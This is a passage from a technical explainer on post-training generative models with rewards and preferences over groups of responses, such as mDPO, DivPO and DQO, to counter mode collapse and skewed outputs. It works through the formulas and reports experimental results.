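# Rewarding Groups of Model Outputs for Diversity and Balance

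## Why judge a group of responses and not each one alone?

Generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, sample their outputs, so the same prompt can produce a different result each time. Developers first train a model to imitate a large body of text or pictures (pretraining), then adjust it using judgements of how good its outputs are (post-training). Each judgement usually rates one output or compares two. A newer line of research judges several outputs together, because some faults can only be seen across a group.

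*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompts to illustrate that some flaws are visible only across a group of responses. The first asks a language model for a random digit. "7" and "3" are equally good answers, but if the model answers "7" in forty conversations out of fifty, it is not giving random digits. The second asks an image generator for "a software engineer". A picture of either a man or a woman is a fair result, but if nineteen out of twenty pictures show men, the group is skewed.

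A response is one output of the model, either text or an image. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A group is several responses sampled independently from the same policy for the same prompt. The run of male engineers is an example of collective bias, a skew in how often different kinds of response appear. A set-level signal is a preference or reward that applies to the whole group.

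### How training on single responses works

Post-training needs a number that says how good a response is. Developers often get it by asking people which of two responses they prefer and fitting a reward model, a network that gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

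Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a one-point gap raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73. If annotators split evenly between the pictures of the male and the female engineer, the fitted scores are equal. Equal scores are right for these two pictures, but the reward then contains no information about how often each should appear.

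The next step is to change the policy π so that it earns a high reward without moving far from the model as it was before this stage, the reference policy π_ref. The standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses sampled from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and β sets the price of separation. The objective has an exact solution:

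π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Z term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that needs only pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

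−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reward and samples fresh responses during training. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, set it out, the algorithm samples n responses to a prompt, scores each one, and computes for response i the advantage

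Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the n rewards) / (standard deviation of the n rewards).

The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of a response. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and the KL penalty still applies.

Despite its name, GRPO scores each response on its own and uses the others only to compute the average reward for comparison. If eight answers to the random-digit prompt are all valid, each gets a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, whether the answers are eight sevens or eight different digits.

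### Why one repeated answer can be optimal

Without the KL term, the expected reward is an average of the rewards of single responses, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest single reward. A policy that always gives one highest-scoring response reaches that maximum. If several responses tie for the highest score, any mixture of them reaches it too, so always answering "7" has the same value as choosing uniformly among ten equally rewarded digits. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding the best of several attempts also always allows an optimal policy with a single answer, as long as there is only one reward function. If the first attempt already scores the maximum, a different second attempt cannot raise the best score.

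The KL term changes this in theory. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) rewrites the negative KL divergence as the entropy of π (its spread) plus the average of log π_ref. The regularised problem therefore has a single best policy, which gives every response some probability if the reference policy does. The paper describes this as avoiding mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on a few kinds of response. But that probability may be too small to preserve variety in practice.

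GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the sizes. Dividing the exact solution for one response by that for another removes Z and leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

If the reference policy gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the higher-reward one becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. A slight bias in the scores, for example from annotators' preference for familiar text, is enough to cause this. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio between the responses' probabilities stays the same, whatever β is. In that case the KL term preserves existing skew as well as variety. A model that answered "7" fifteen times as often as "2" before training should still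 do so afterwards.

The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it had favoured at the start. The formula predicts less collapse than this, unless the original preference was already extreme. A likely reason is that training itself widens an early lead. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer, the more probable of two equally rewarded answers is sampled more often, so its score is raised more, and its lead grows as long as the policy still produces wrong answers.

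Researchers disagree about which term in the training objective causes the loss of diversity. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute it to the direction of the KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises, which favours some high-probability regions of the target and neglects others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the expected reward itself, which the KL term only counteracts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues add that the usual intuition about direction comes from restrictive models such as a single bell curve, and that a flexible policy can match a target with many peaks under either direction. Their formula seems to settle the question for the exact optimum, because the reward, reference policy and β determine the target, which is often narrow. The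 direction may still matter for a policy that has not yet reached its optimum.

### Measures of diversity

A diversity measure gives a group a number for how much its members differ. Take n responses and sort them into clusters that say the same thing, so that cluster c holds a share p_c of the group. The measures in common use are these:

- Mean pairwise distance averages d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of different members. The distance d can be 0 within a cluster and 1 across clusters, or one minus the cosine similarity of embeddings (vectors of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).
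- The cluster ratio is the number of distinct clusters divided by n.
- Entropy is −Σ p_c log p_c. Its exponential is the effective number of clusters; a value of 3 corresponds to three equally common ones.
- The Simpson index is 1 − Σ p_c², the chance that two members drawn with replacement come from different clusters.
- The determinant of a similarity matrix uses a table with the similarity of every pair and ones on the diagonal. For two responses with similarity s it equals 1 − s².
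- Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. For a prompt with success rate p it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark averages this over its prompts.

They differ even on groups as small as AAAB and AABB, where A and B are two kinds of response.

| Measure | AAAB | AABB |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct clusters divided by group size | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simpson index | 0.375 | 0.5 |
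| Mean pairwise distance (0 or 1) | 0.5 | 0.667 |

Both groups contain two clusters, so they have the same cluster ratio. A reward based on that ratio would not increase if a group moved from a three-to-one split to an even one. The other two measures are higher for the even split. The Simpson index is (n − 1)/n times the other measure because it includes each member's comparison with itself.

The determinant is zero for both groups if the copies are exact, because a single repeated member makes it zero. If members of the same cluster have similarity 0.9 and members of different clusters have similarity 0, the determinant is 0.028 for AAAB and 0.036 for AABB. AAAB and ABBB score the same on every measure in the table. When it matters which kind is rare, as with the engineers, training also needs a target distribution, which specifies how often each kind should appear.

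Pass@k measures coverage of correct answers rather than variety itself, so a policy that repeats one right answer scores 1. It reveals lost variety only across a set of problems. For example, a model that solves one problem half the time and another a tenth of the time has an average pass@1 of 0.30 and an average pass@16 of about 0.91. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, its average pass@1 rises to 0.50, but its average pass@16 falls to 0.50.

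### How much variety post-training removes

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing models before and after training. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two chat models from Meta's Llama family with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a reward model for quality. They then counted the distinct answers among ten samples per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, rose from 31.9% to 48.7%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 2.95 to 2.31. The trained models repeated the same few ideas, but their wording stayed varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8% in the smaller model and rose in the larger one.

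The size of this loss varies with the model, the reward and the training settings, so the drop in the smaller Llama model should not serve as a general figure. When GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B with similar prompts and a different reward model, the average number of distinct answers fell only from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the error bars of about 0.25, but the average distance between embeddings dropped from 0.220 to 0.193.

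Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a program can decide whether two final answers are equal. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) treated a training run as a series of samples and compared it with the same number of samples from the base model before this training. Reinforcement learning solved questions faster at first, then slowed, and eventually solved fewer of its own training questions than sampling from the base model did. The number of distinct answers fell even on questions that the model had never solved. Every reward on those questions is zero, so they could not have caused the narrowing directly, and it must have spread from the solved questions through the parameters that all questions share. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a wider pattern in training with checkable rewards, in which pass@k frequently declines while pass@1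 improves.

Surveys of finished models are broader but cannot isolate the effect of post-training. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, drew ten independent samples from each of 20 chat models for each of 1,100 prompts. Two responses counted as different if someone who had read one would still benefit from reading the other. A trained classifier judged this, agreeing with human labels on 79% of held-out pairs according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Smaller models usually varied more than larger ones in the same family. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters averaged 6.74, for example, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion averaged 3.20. These models have since been superseded, and they had all been through post-training, so the ranking does not show how much that stage reduced their variety.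 A low count is also not always a fault. Zhang and colleagues note that a person asked for the best car will name the same car each time, while a population will name many.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries. The average cosine similarity among a model's 50 responses to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so a score of 0.8 suggests near-repetition.

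Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, reproduced the number but disputed its meaning. Fifteen newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had an average similarity of 0.805. But 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, which shows real convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. No one has yet collected matched human responses, and people may well give similar answers too.

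The before-and-after comparisons are therefore better support for the claim that post-training itself reduces variety. They come from small open models, mostly released in 2024.

### What independent sampling allows

Even a perfect policy repeats answers when its responses are independent. Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers and the policy gives each with probability one quarter. A particular answer is missing from four draws with probability 0.75^4, or about 0.32, so the expected number of distinct answers is 4(1 − 0.75^4) = 2.73. All four appear in only 9% of groups. No other set of probabilities gives a higher expected number. The same calculation helps in interpreting NoveltyBench scores. One of the benchmark's prompts asks for the roll of a 20-sided die, and a fair die would show about 8 different faces in ten rolls, on average.

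Asking for several answers within one output removes this limit, because the model produces each answer with the earlier ones in its context. Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeatedly requesting a new answer in the same conversation. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro then roughly matched the variety of eight human writers, whereas a general instruction to be original had barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same difference without requesting several answers. Of their 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time, 132 offered several. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all the responses, but 1.86 among the 617 that gave only one metaphor.

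So the models can produce the alternatives, and a user who wants five ideas can ask for five. But asking for a list does not help when a thousand users each receive one answer, or when an image service draws one engineer per request. A policy can write varied lists and still put the same item first in every one. For independent requests, the variety has to come from the policy's own probabilities, and changing those requires training on a signal that depends on more than one response.

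## How can a preference between two groups train a model?

The most direct signal of this kind is a comparison between two groups of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Wang and colleagues derived two losses for training on such comparisons, multi-sample DPO (mDPO) and multi-sample IPO (mIPO). Wang explains the motive in his dissertation, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences* (2025). His earlier method replaced the KL divergence with other divergences to keep the policy's entropy high, but he came to regard control through entropy as "too crude". High entropy alone does not produce the distribution a developer wants, such as equal numbers of female and male engineers.

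### From single responses to groups

Let r(G, x) be the reward of a group G for prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model carries over directly:

P(G_w preferred to G_l) = σ(r(G_w, x) − r(G_l, x)),

where G_w is the chosen group and G_l the rejected one. At this stage r can be any function of the group, including a diversity measure. The policy should maximise

E[r(G, x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation now runs over groups sampled from π. Wang and colleagues then repeat the central step of DPO and solve for the reward:

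r(G, x) = β log[π(G|x) / π_ref(G|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels, as it does in DPO. What remains to be worked out is π(G|x), the probability of the whole group. Its k members are independent samples, so this probability is a product:

π(G|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) · … · π(y_k|x).

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which grows with the size of the group. To remove that effect, Wang and colleagues replace the product with its geometric mean (its k-th root), so the sum becomes an average. The same average follows from the objective above if the penalty is counted per response, because the KL divergence between groups of k independent responses is k times the divergence for a single response.

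Write h(y) for log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], the log ratio of a single response, and h̄(G) for its average over a group. The mDPO loss is then

−log σ( β [h̄(G_w) − h̄(G_l)] ).

With one response in each group, this is ordinary DPO.

mIPO extends identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected responses widens, so it can overfit the preference data. IPO instead moves the gap towards a fixed target, and mIPO does the same with group averages:

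( h̄(G_w) − h̄(G_l) − 1/(2τ) )².

The constant τ sets the target. At τ = 0.1, the chosen group's average log ratio should exceed the rejected group's by 5.

### Estimating the losses from a few samples

The averages in both losses are exact if an annotator compared the same two groups of k responses used in training. But Wang and colleagues also let a group represent a whole distribution, such as all the responses a model might give to the prompt. The true loss then contains the means μ_w and μ_l over the two distributions, but training has only k samples from each.

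Squaring a noisy average gives too large a result on average. With c for the target 1/(2τ), and σ_w² and σ_l² for the variances of h in the two distributions,

E[(h̄(G_w) − h̄(G_l) − c)²] = (μ_w − μ_l − c)² + σ_w²/k + σ_l²/k.

The last two terms are the bias. The sample variances, calculated with k − 1 in the denominator, are unbiased estimates of σ_w² and σ_l², so dividing each by k and subtracting both from the loss corrects it. This requires only two samples from each group. Suppose the chosen log ratios are 1 and 3, the rejected ones are −1 and 1, and the target is 1. The uncorrected squared loss is (2 − 0 − 1)² = 1. Both sample variances are 2, so the correction is 2/2 + 2/2 = 2 and the estimate is −1. A single estimate can be negative, even though the quantity it estimates never is, because the estimates are correct only on average.

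The logistic loss has no such correction. It is convex, so noise in the averages again makes the estimate too high, but the size of the error depends on the whole distribution, not only its variance. An unbiased estimator, which Wang and colleagues call "challenging", is impossible in general with a fixed number of samples. If h can take only two values, the expected value of any formula based on k samples per group is a polynomial in the probabilities of those values, but the logistic loss is not a polynomial.

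The bias may matter little in practice. To a first approximation, it is at most β²(σ_w² + σ_l²)/(8k). With β = 0.01, k = 5 and both variances equal to 25, this bound is about 0.0001, compared with a starting loss of 0.69. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues using a simple squared function, the corrected estimator had a smaller error for small samples, and the difference shrank as k grew.

### What an average of scores cannot express

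The derivation began with a reward that could be any function of a group and ended with an average of separate scores. The random-digit prompt shows what was lost. Suppose annotators prefer {3, 5} to {3, 3}, and also prefer {3, 5} to {5, 5}, because they want variety. With s(y) = β h(y), mDPO gives the three groups these rewards:

- {3, 5} gets (s(3) + s(5))/2.
- {3, 3} gets s(3).
- {5, 5} gets s(5).

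The average of two numbers cannot exceed both of them, so no policy can satisfy both preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that {3, 5} beats {3, 3} is σ((s(5) − s(3))/2), and the probability that it beats {5, 5} is σ((s(3) − s(5))/2). These two probabilities add up to 1. If annotators prefer the mixed group nine times out of ten in both comparisons, the best fit is s(3) = s(5), which gives the mixed group a 50% chance of winning each comparison.

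A dataset with equal numbers of the two comparisons, all labelled in favour of variety, would leave the model as skewed as before, because equal scores preserve the reference policy's skew. mIPO has the same limitation because it uses the same averages.

For a reward that favours mixed groups, the exact optimum is a joint distribution in which the members of a group depend on each other, so that a 3 makes a 5 more likely. A policy that samples each member independently cannot produce this distribution. When the group's reward is written in terms of such a policy, the factorisation restricts it to a sum of separate rewards for each member.

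This objection is an inference from the formula, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss it. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that a single response maximises a scalar objective, and proposes a non-additive reward for the whole set. It scores each response on several criteria and weights the criteria at random. The set's reward is the highest weighted score among its responses, averaged over the random weights. Adding a missing response that would be best under some weighting therefore always increases the reward. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also avoids the limit, by scoring the diversity of each group as a whole and comparing that score with those of other groups.

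### Why training can still work

mDPO can still make a model more varied when the chosen and rejected groups contain different proportions of each answer. Let w(y) be the share of answer y in the chosen group and l(y) its share in the rejected group. The difference between the two group rewards is

Σ [w(y) − l(y)] · s(y), summed over all answers y.

If the chosen group is {1, 3, 5, 7, 9} and the rejected group is {7, 7, 7, 7, 3}, each answer's weight is its share of the chosen group minus its share of the rejected group. The weight on 7 is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, the weights on 1, 5 and 9 are +0.2, and the weight on 3 is zero. Training lowers the score of 7 and raises the scores of 1, 5 and 9. This changes how often the model gives each individual answer, and variety increases because the model gave too many 7s before.

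*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivative of a loss with the same form as mDPO's. In that derivative, every member of the chosen group has the same coefficient, whether it is unique or one of several copies. The total push on an answer therefore depends only on how often it appears in the two groups.

The mDPO loss keeps pushing the frequencies in the same direction after they are balanced. Suppose a model answers 3 nine times out of ten and 5 otherwise, the chosen group is always {3, 5}, and the rejected groups are pairs sampled from this model before training. Of these pairs, 81% are {3, 3} and 1% are {5, 5}; the rest are mixed and have no effect. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when the odds of 5 against 3 have grown by a factor of 81², or 6,561. Before training, 3 is nine times as likely as 5, but at this minimum, 5 is 729 times as likely as 3. A smaller β increases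 the overshoot.

Sampling new rejected groups from the current policy during training would prevent most of this. As fives become more common, {5, 5} would appear more often among the rejected groups, which would counteract the increase. In the same example at β = 0.1, training would settle at about 95 fives for every 100 threes.

Training on fixed data requires another way to constrain the policy, so in some experiments Wang and colleagues add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the loss, the average of −log π(y|x) over the chosen responses. They describe the term as an anchor, since DPO controls only the gap between chosen and rejected responses and the probabilities of both can fall. Without it, their models tended to generate numbers outside the requested range. The term also pushes the policy toward the distribution of the chosen data, because it is lowest when the policy gives each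 answer as often as those data do. Uniform chosen data therefore supply a uniform target distribution.

Ordinary DPO can also learn from the difference in composition. If each training pair contains one random answer from the chosen group and one from the rejected group, each answer's average share on either side of the pairs matches its share in the corresponding group. At the start of training, when every log ratio is zero, DPO and mDPO have the same expected gradient, but mDPO has less sampling noise.

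With the squared loss, the expected IPO loss on random pairs equals the mIPO loss plus σ_w² + σ_l², which is the whole bias from the formula above with k = 1. IPO therefore penalises any spread of log ratios within the chosen group, and mIPO removes this penalty. Correcting a skew requires such a spread, because the log ratio of 7 has to fall while those of other digits rise.

### The random-integer experiment

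Wang and colleagues tested both losses in 2024 on Llama 3-8B, a small chat model that strongly favoured 7 when asked for a random digit. Each training prompt asked for a random integer in an interval that started between 0 and 1,000 and ended 5 to 10 higher. The training data had about 3,000 pairs of groups, with five responses in each group. The chosen groups followed a uniform distribution and the rejected groups did not. The test used 100 prompts, with intervals that could be much wider than in training. For each prompt, the model with the higher predictive entropy won.

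mIPO beat IPO on 95% of the prompts, and mDPO beat DPO on 80%. After training with mIPO, the distribution over digits was close to uniform. But the single-response methods had also learned a great deal. IPO beat the supervised fine-tuning baseline on 98% of prompts and DPO on 99%, about the same as the 99% for each of the group methods. This is what one would expect if single pairs already carry the difference in composition. The larger advantage of mIPO over IPO also fits the extra variance penalty in IPO, although the two families had different NLL weights as well.

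These win rates measure how often one model's outputs were more varied than another's, but not by how much. Higher entropy is an imperfect measure of success, because numbers outside the interval can raise it too.

### The fiction experiment

The second experiment from 2024 used more than 8,000 prompts for short stories. To build the chosen groups, Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3-8B for five stories per prompt, each in a different genre: fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance or horror. For the rejected groups, they gave Llama 2-7B, an older and weaker model, the same prompts without a genre. They trained Llama 3-8B on this data and used GPT-4o to judge both genre and quality. The quality score is the number of "yes" answers to 14 questions about the writing.

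The table gives the KL divergence between each model's genre distribution and a uniform one, where lower is better. The effective number of genres is 5 · e^(−KL), if the divergences use natural logarithms.

| Method | Responses per group | KL from uniform | Effective number of genres | Quality (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.170 | 4.2 | 10.57 |
| mDPO | 3 | 0.126 | 4.4 | 10.67 |
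| mDPO | 5 | 0.142 | 4.3 | 11.48 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.125 | 4.4 | 10.62 |
| mIPO | 3 | 0.094 | 4.6 | 11.19 |
| mIPO | 5 | 0.050 | 4.8 | 10.81 |

All four group models spread their stories more evenly across genres than their single-response counterparts and had higher quality scores. The gains are modest, since the DPO model already had 4.2 effective genres out of a possible 5. Larger groups did not always help. mDPO was more balanced with three responses than with five, and mIPO wrote better stories with three. The vocabulary hardly changed, as the share of distinct two-word sequences rose only from 0.187 with DPO to 0.192 with five-response mDPO. An even spread of genres across all stories also does not guarantee that a single prompt leads to several genres.

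The cause of the gain is hard to identify because the chosen stories differ from the rejected ones both in the model that wrote them and in the explicit request for a genre, so a model trained on the pairs learns quality and genre at once. The baselines had the same kind of data but used one story from each group, where the group methods used three or five, so some of the gain may come from the additional stories. Nobody compared the groups as groups in either experiment. The way the groups were built determined the labels in advance, so these results do not show that the losses can learn from people's judgements of variety. The same applies to the tests on pictures of people in different occupations, for which Wang and colleagues, and independently the image method PopAlign, used similar group comparisons.

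More recent work supports the suspicion that additional responses help by themselves. Leng and colleagues trained open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on groups of up to 16 responses, which a reward model split into a better and a worse half. They found that several group losses, including the one with the mDPO form, consistently beat training on single pairs, and that the NLL term was important for both performance and stability. Their tests measured quality, and the split did not take variety into account.

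Other multi-response losses are also designed to improve quality. For example, the loss in *Multi-Preference Optimization* by Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) raises the chosen group's share of the summed exponentiated scores. A single good response can raise that share by itself if it is very probable.

### Choosing one pair from a pool

Another approach keeps the ordinary DPO loss and uses the group only to select the training pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, call their method DivPO. It works as follows for each prompt:

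1. Sample N responses from the model and score each with a reward model.
2. Put responses whose reward is close to the highest into a chosen set, and those close to the lowest into a rejected set. A threshold ρ defines "close" as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest reward.
3. Take the most unusual response in the chosen set as the preferred one, and the least unusual response in the rejected set as the rejected one.
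4. Train on this pair with the DPO loss.

At ρ = 0 the method compares the best response with the worst, as DPO usually does. At ρ = 50% it considers every response in the pool. Lanchantin and colleagues used three measures of how unusual a response is: its low probability under the model, the rarity of its words in the pool, and another language model's judgment.

DivPO's loss still scores each response separately, so it has the same additive limit as mDPO. But its labels depend on the pool. Where all valid digits earn the same reward, a 3 is preferred in a pool full of 5s and rejected in a pool full of 3s. If training keeps sampling new pools, the changing labels can correct an overshoot, just as fresh rejected groups can.

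The first task asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person, with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. The original model named more than 10% of these people "Astrid". Every response in the valid format had the same reward, so DivPO compared a rare valid response with a common one. The researchers sampled 10,000 outputs and divided the number of distinct names, cities or occupations by the number of valid outputs. The table shows this ratio averaged over the three attributes. The DivPO rows use word rarity, and online training samples new responses as the model trains.

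| Model | Distinct values per valid output | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The advertised gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between the two online methods. Comparing online DivPO with the original model understates the improvement, because a smaller set of valid outputs naturally contains fewer repeats. The original model produced about 1,390 distinct first names, while online DivPO produced about 5,190. Fresh sampling helped when word rarity was the criterion, but when model probability was the criterion, it raised the average only from 45.7% to 46.3%.

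In the second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. The pool contained 100 responses per title, and the test measure was the number of distinct words across 16 responses. With model probability as the criterion and ρ = 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used 31 different words and repeated "witness" 11 times, while the DivPO model used 58 at the same average reward. Compared with the original model, DivPO produced 35.1% more distinct words with model probability as the criterion, 15.7% more with word rarity and 2% more with a language model as the judge. Its reward was higher than the original model's in all three cases.

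The gain was much smaller for full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave the word lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each. The stories contained an average of 708 distinct words per title with the DPO lists, 766 with the original model's own lists, and 814 with the DivPO lists at ρ = 30%, which is 15% more than with DPO. At ρ = 10%, DivPO came close to DPO in reward but reached only 737 distinct words, recovering about half of the variety that DPO had removed. DivPO led to more distinct words than the original model only at ρ = 20% and above, and at 20% its reward was slightly below the original's.

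DivPO favours whatever is rare among good enough responses, so nobody has to specify a target distribution. That is convenient for stories, but for the software engineers it means that the rarity measure determines which differences count and how often each kind should appear.

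## How can a reward pay a group for being diverse?

DivPO uses rarity only to choose training pairs. Reinforcement learning can reward diversity more directly, because algorithms such as GRPO already sample a group of responses to each prompt. A program can measure how much the responses differ and include the result in the reward. The developer has to decide how to measure difference and how to combine it with quality.

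Let rᵢ be the quality reward of response i in a group G of n responses, and r̄ the average of these rewards. Let Dᵢ be the average distance between response i and the other n − 1 members, and D(G) a diversity measure for the whole group. The main designs are:

| Design | Reward |
|---|---|
| Weighted bonus | r̄ + λ · D(G) |
| Determinant bonus | r₁ + … + rₙ + α · log det L, where L is a table of similarities |
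| Quality times distance | rᵢ · Dᵢ, separately for each response |
| Average quality times group diversity | r̄ · D(G) |

### Adding a weighted bonus

Take D(G) to be the mean pairwise distance, with distance 0 within a cluster and 1 across clusters. Two independent responses fall into different clusters with probability 1 − Σ p_c², where p_c is now the policy's probability for cluster c. Without a KL penalty, the policy therefore maximises

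Σ p_c r_c + λ(1 − Σ p_c²).

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one cluster to another brings no gain, so r_c − 2λp_c is the same for every cluster the policy uses. Clusters with equal rewards therefore have equal probabilities, however small λ is. For example, ten equally good digits would each appear a tenth of the time.

Whether the best policy gives wrong answers depends on the diversity weight λ. Suppose A is correct with reward 1 and C is wrong with reward 0. The best policy always answers A when λ is at most 1/2. Above that, it answers C with probability 1/2 − 1/(4λ), which is a quarter at λ = 1. If there are m equally correct answers, the best policy gives no wrong ones until λ exceeds m/2. A weight of 2 is therefore harmless for a prompt with ten right answers but damaging for a prompt with one, and a developer seldom knows how many right answers a prompt has.

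### Measuring volume instead of distance

Average distance, too, has a weakness, because it can score a group with duplicates above a group without them. Suppose the distance is one minus the cosine similarity of embeddings. If a group of four contains two copies each of two responses whose embeddings point in opposite directions, its average distance is 1.33. Four responses with mutually perpendicular embeddings have an average distance of only 1, although they contain twice as many ideas. A bonus on average distance can therefore train a model to alternate between two extremes.

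Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use a determinant to avoid this. Their method, DQO, turns each response into an embedding of length one with a small pretrained network and fills the table L with the dot products of every pair. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span, so it is largest when they are all perpendicular. If the members of a group could depend on each other, and α equalled the KL weight β, the exact optimum would give each group a probability proportional to

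det L · π_ref(y₁|x) exp(r₁/α) · … · π_ref(yₙ|x) exp(rₙ/α).

In geometric terms, a higher reward lengthens a response's vector, and the most probable groups have long vectors in different directions.

The formula can't be used as it stands, because an exact copy makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Every policy that writes text has some chance of repeating itself, so its expected bonus would be minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry of L. For a group of four, the logarithm then ranges from 1.61 for exact copies to 2.77 for perpendicular embeddings. A group with two embeddings pointing one way and two pointing the opposite way also gets 1.61, because all four lie on one line, but text embeddings seldom point in opposite directions.

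A small test shows the difference between the two measures. Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and then sampled 100 answers:

- With GRPO and no bonus, the model named Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times.
- With a bonus on pairwise distance, it named New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, and Budapest and Barcelona for the rest.
- With the determinant, it named eleven cities, led by Budapest (45), Chiang Mai (22) and New Orleans (19).

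The effective number of cities, calculated from these counts, is 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6. The determinant did best, but seven of its eleven cities appeared only once.

The larger tests used two small models. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 5.92 per response after DQO, against 5.65 after training on reward alone. The best of ten responses scored 8.74, against 8.39, and the share of distinct four-word sequences was 0.69, against 0.64. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 76.3% of problems in one attempt after DQO, against 76.8% after GRPO. With ten attempts, it solved 91.2% after DQO, against 87.9% after GRPO. A rival method that adds an entropy term did slightly better than DQO on GSM8K, solving 77.0% in one attempt and 92.6% in ten, but did much worse on Dolly.

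The evidence that DQO improves single responses on Dolly is weak. The score comes from the same kind of reward model used in training, and the same DQO setting scored 5.92 in one comparison and 6.56 in another, a gap more than twice the claimed improvement. The gain in variety has better support. In a small human study with 18 prompts, people rated the DQO responses as more varied on 17 prompts and equally varied on one.

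The correction to the diagonal also controls how severely the bonus penalises near-duplicates. When Chen and colleagues added 0.1 instead of 1, the share of distinct four-word sequences on Dolly rose to 0.96, but the score of a single response fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Halving α restored most of the lost quality.

### Multiplying quality by distance

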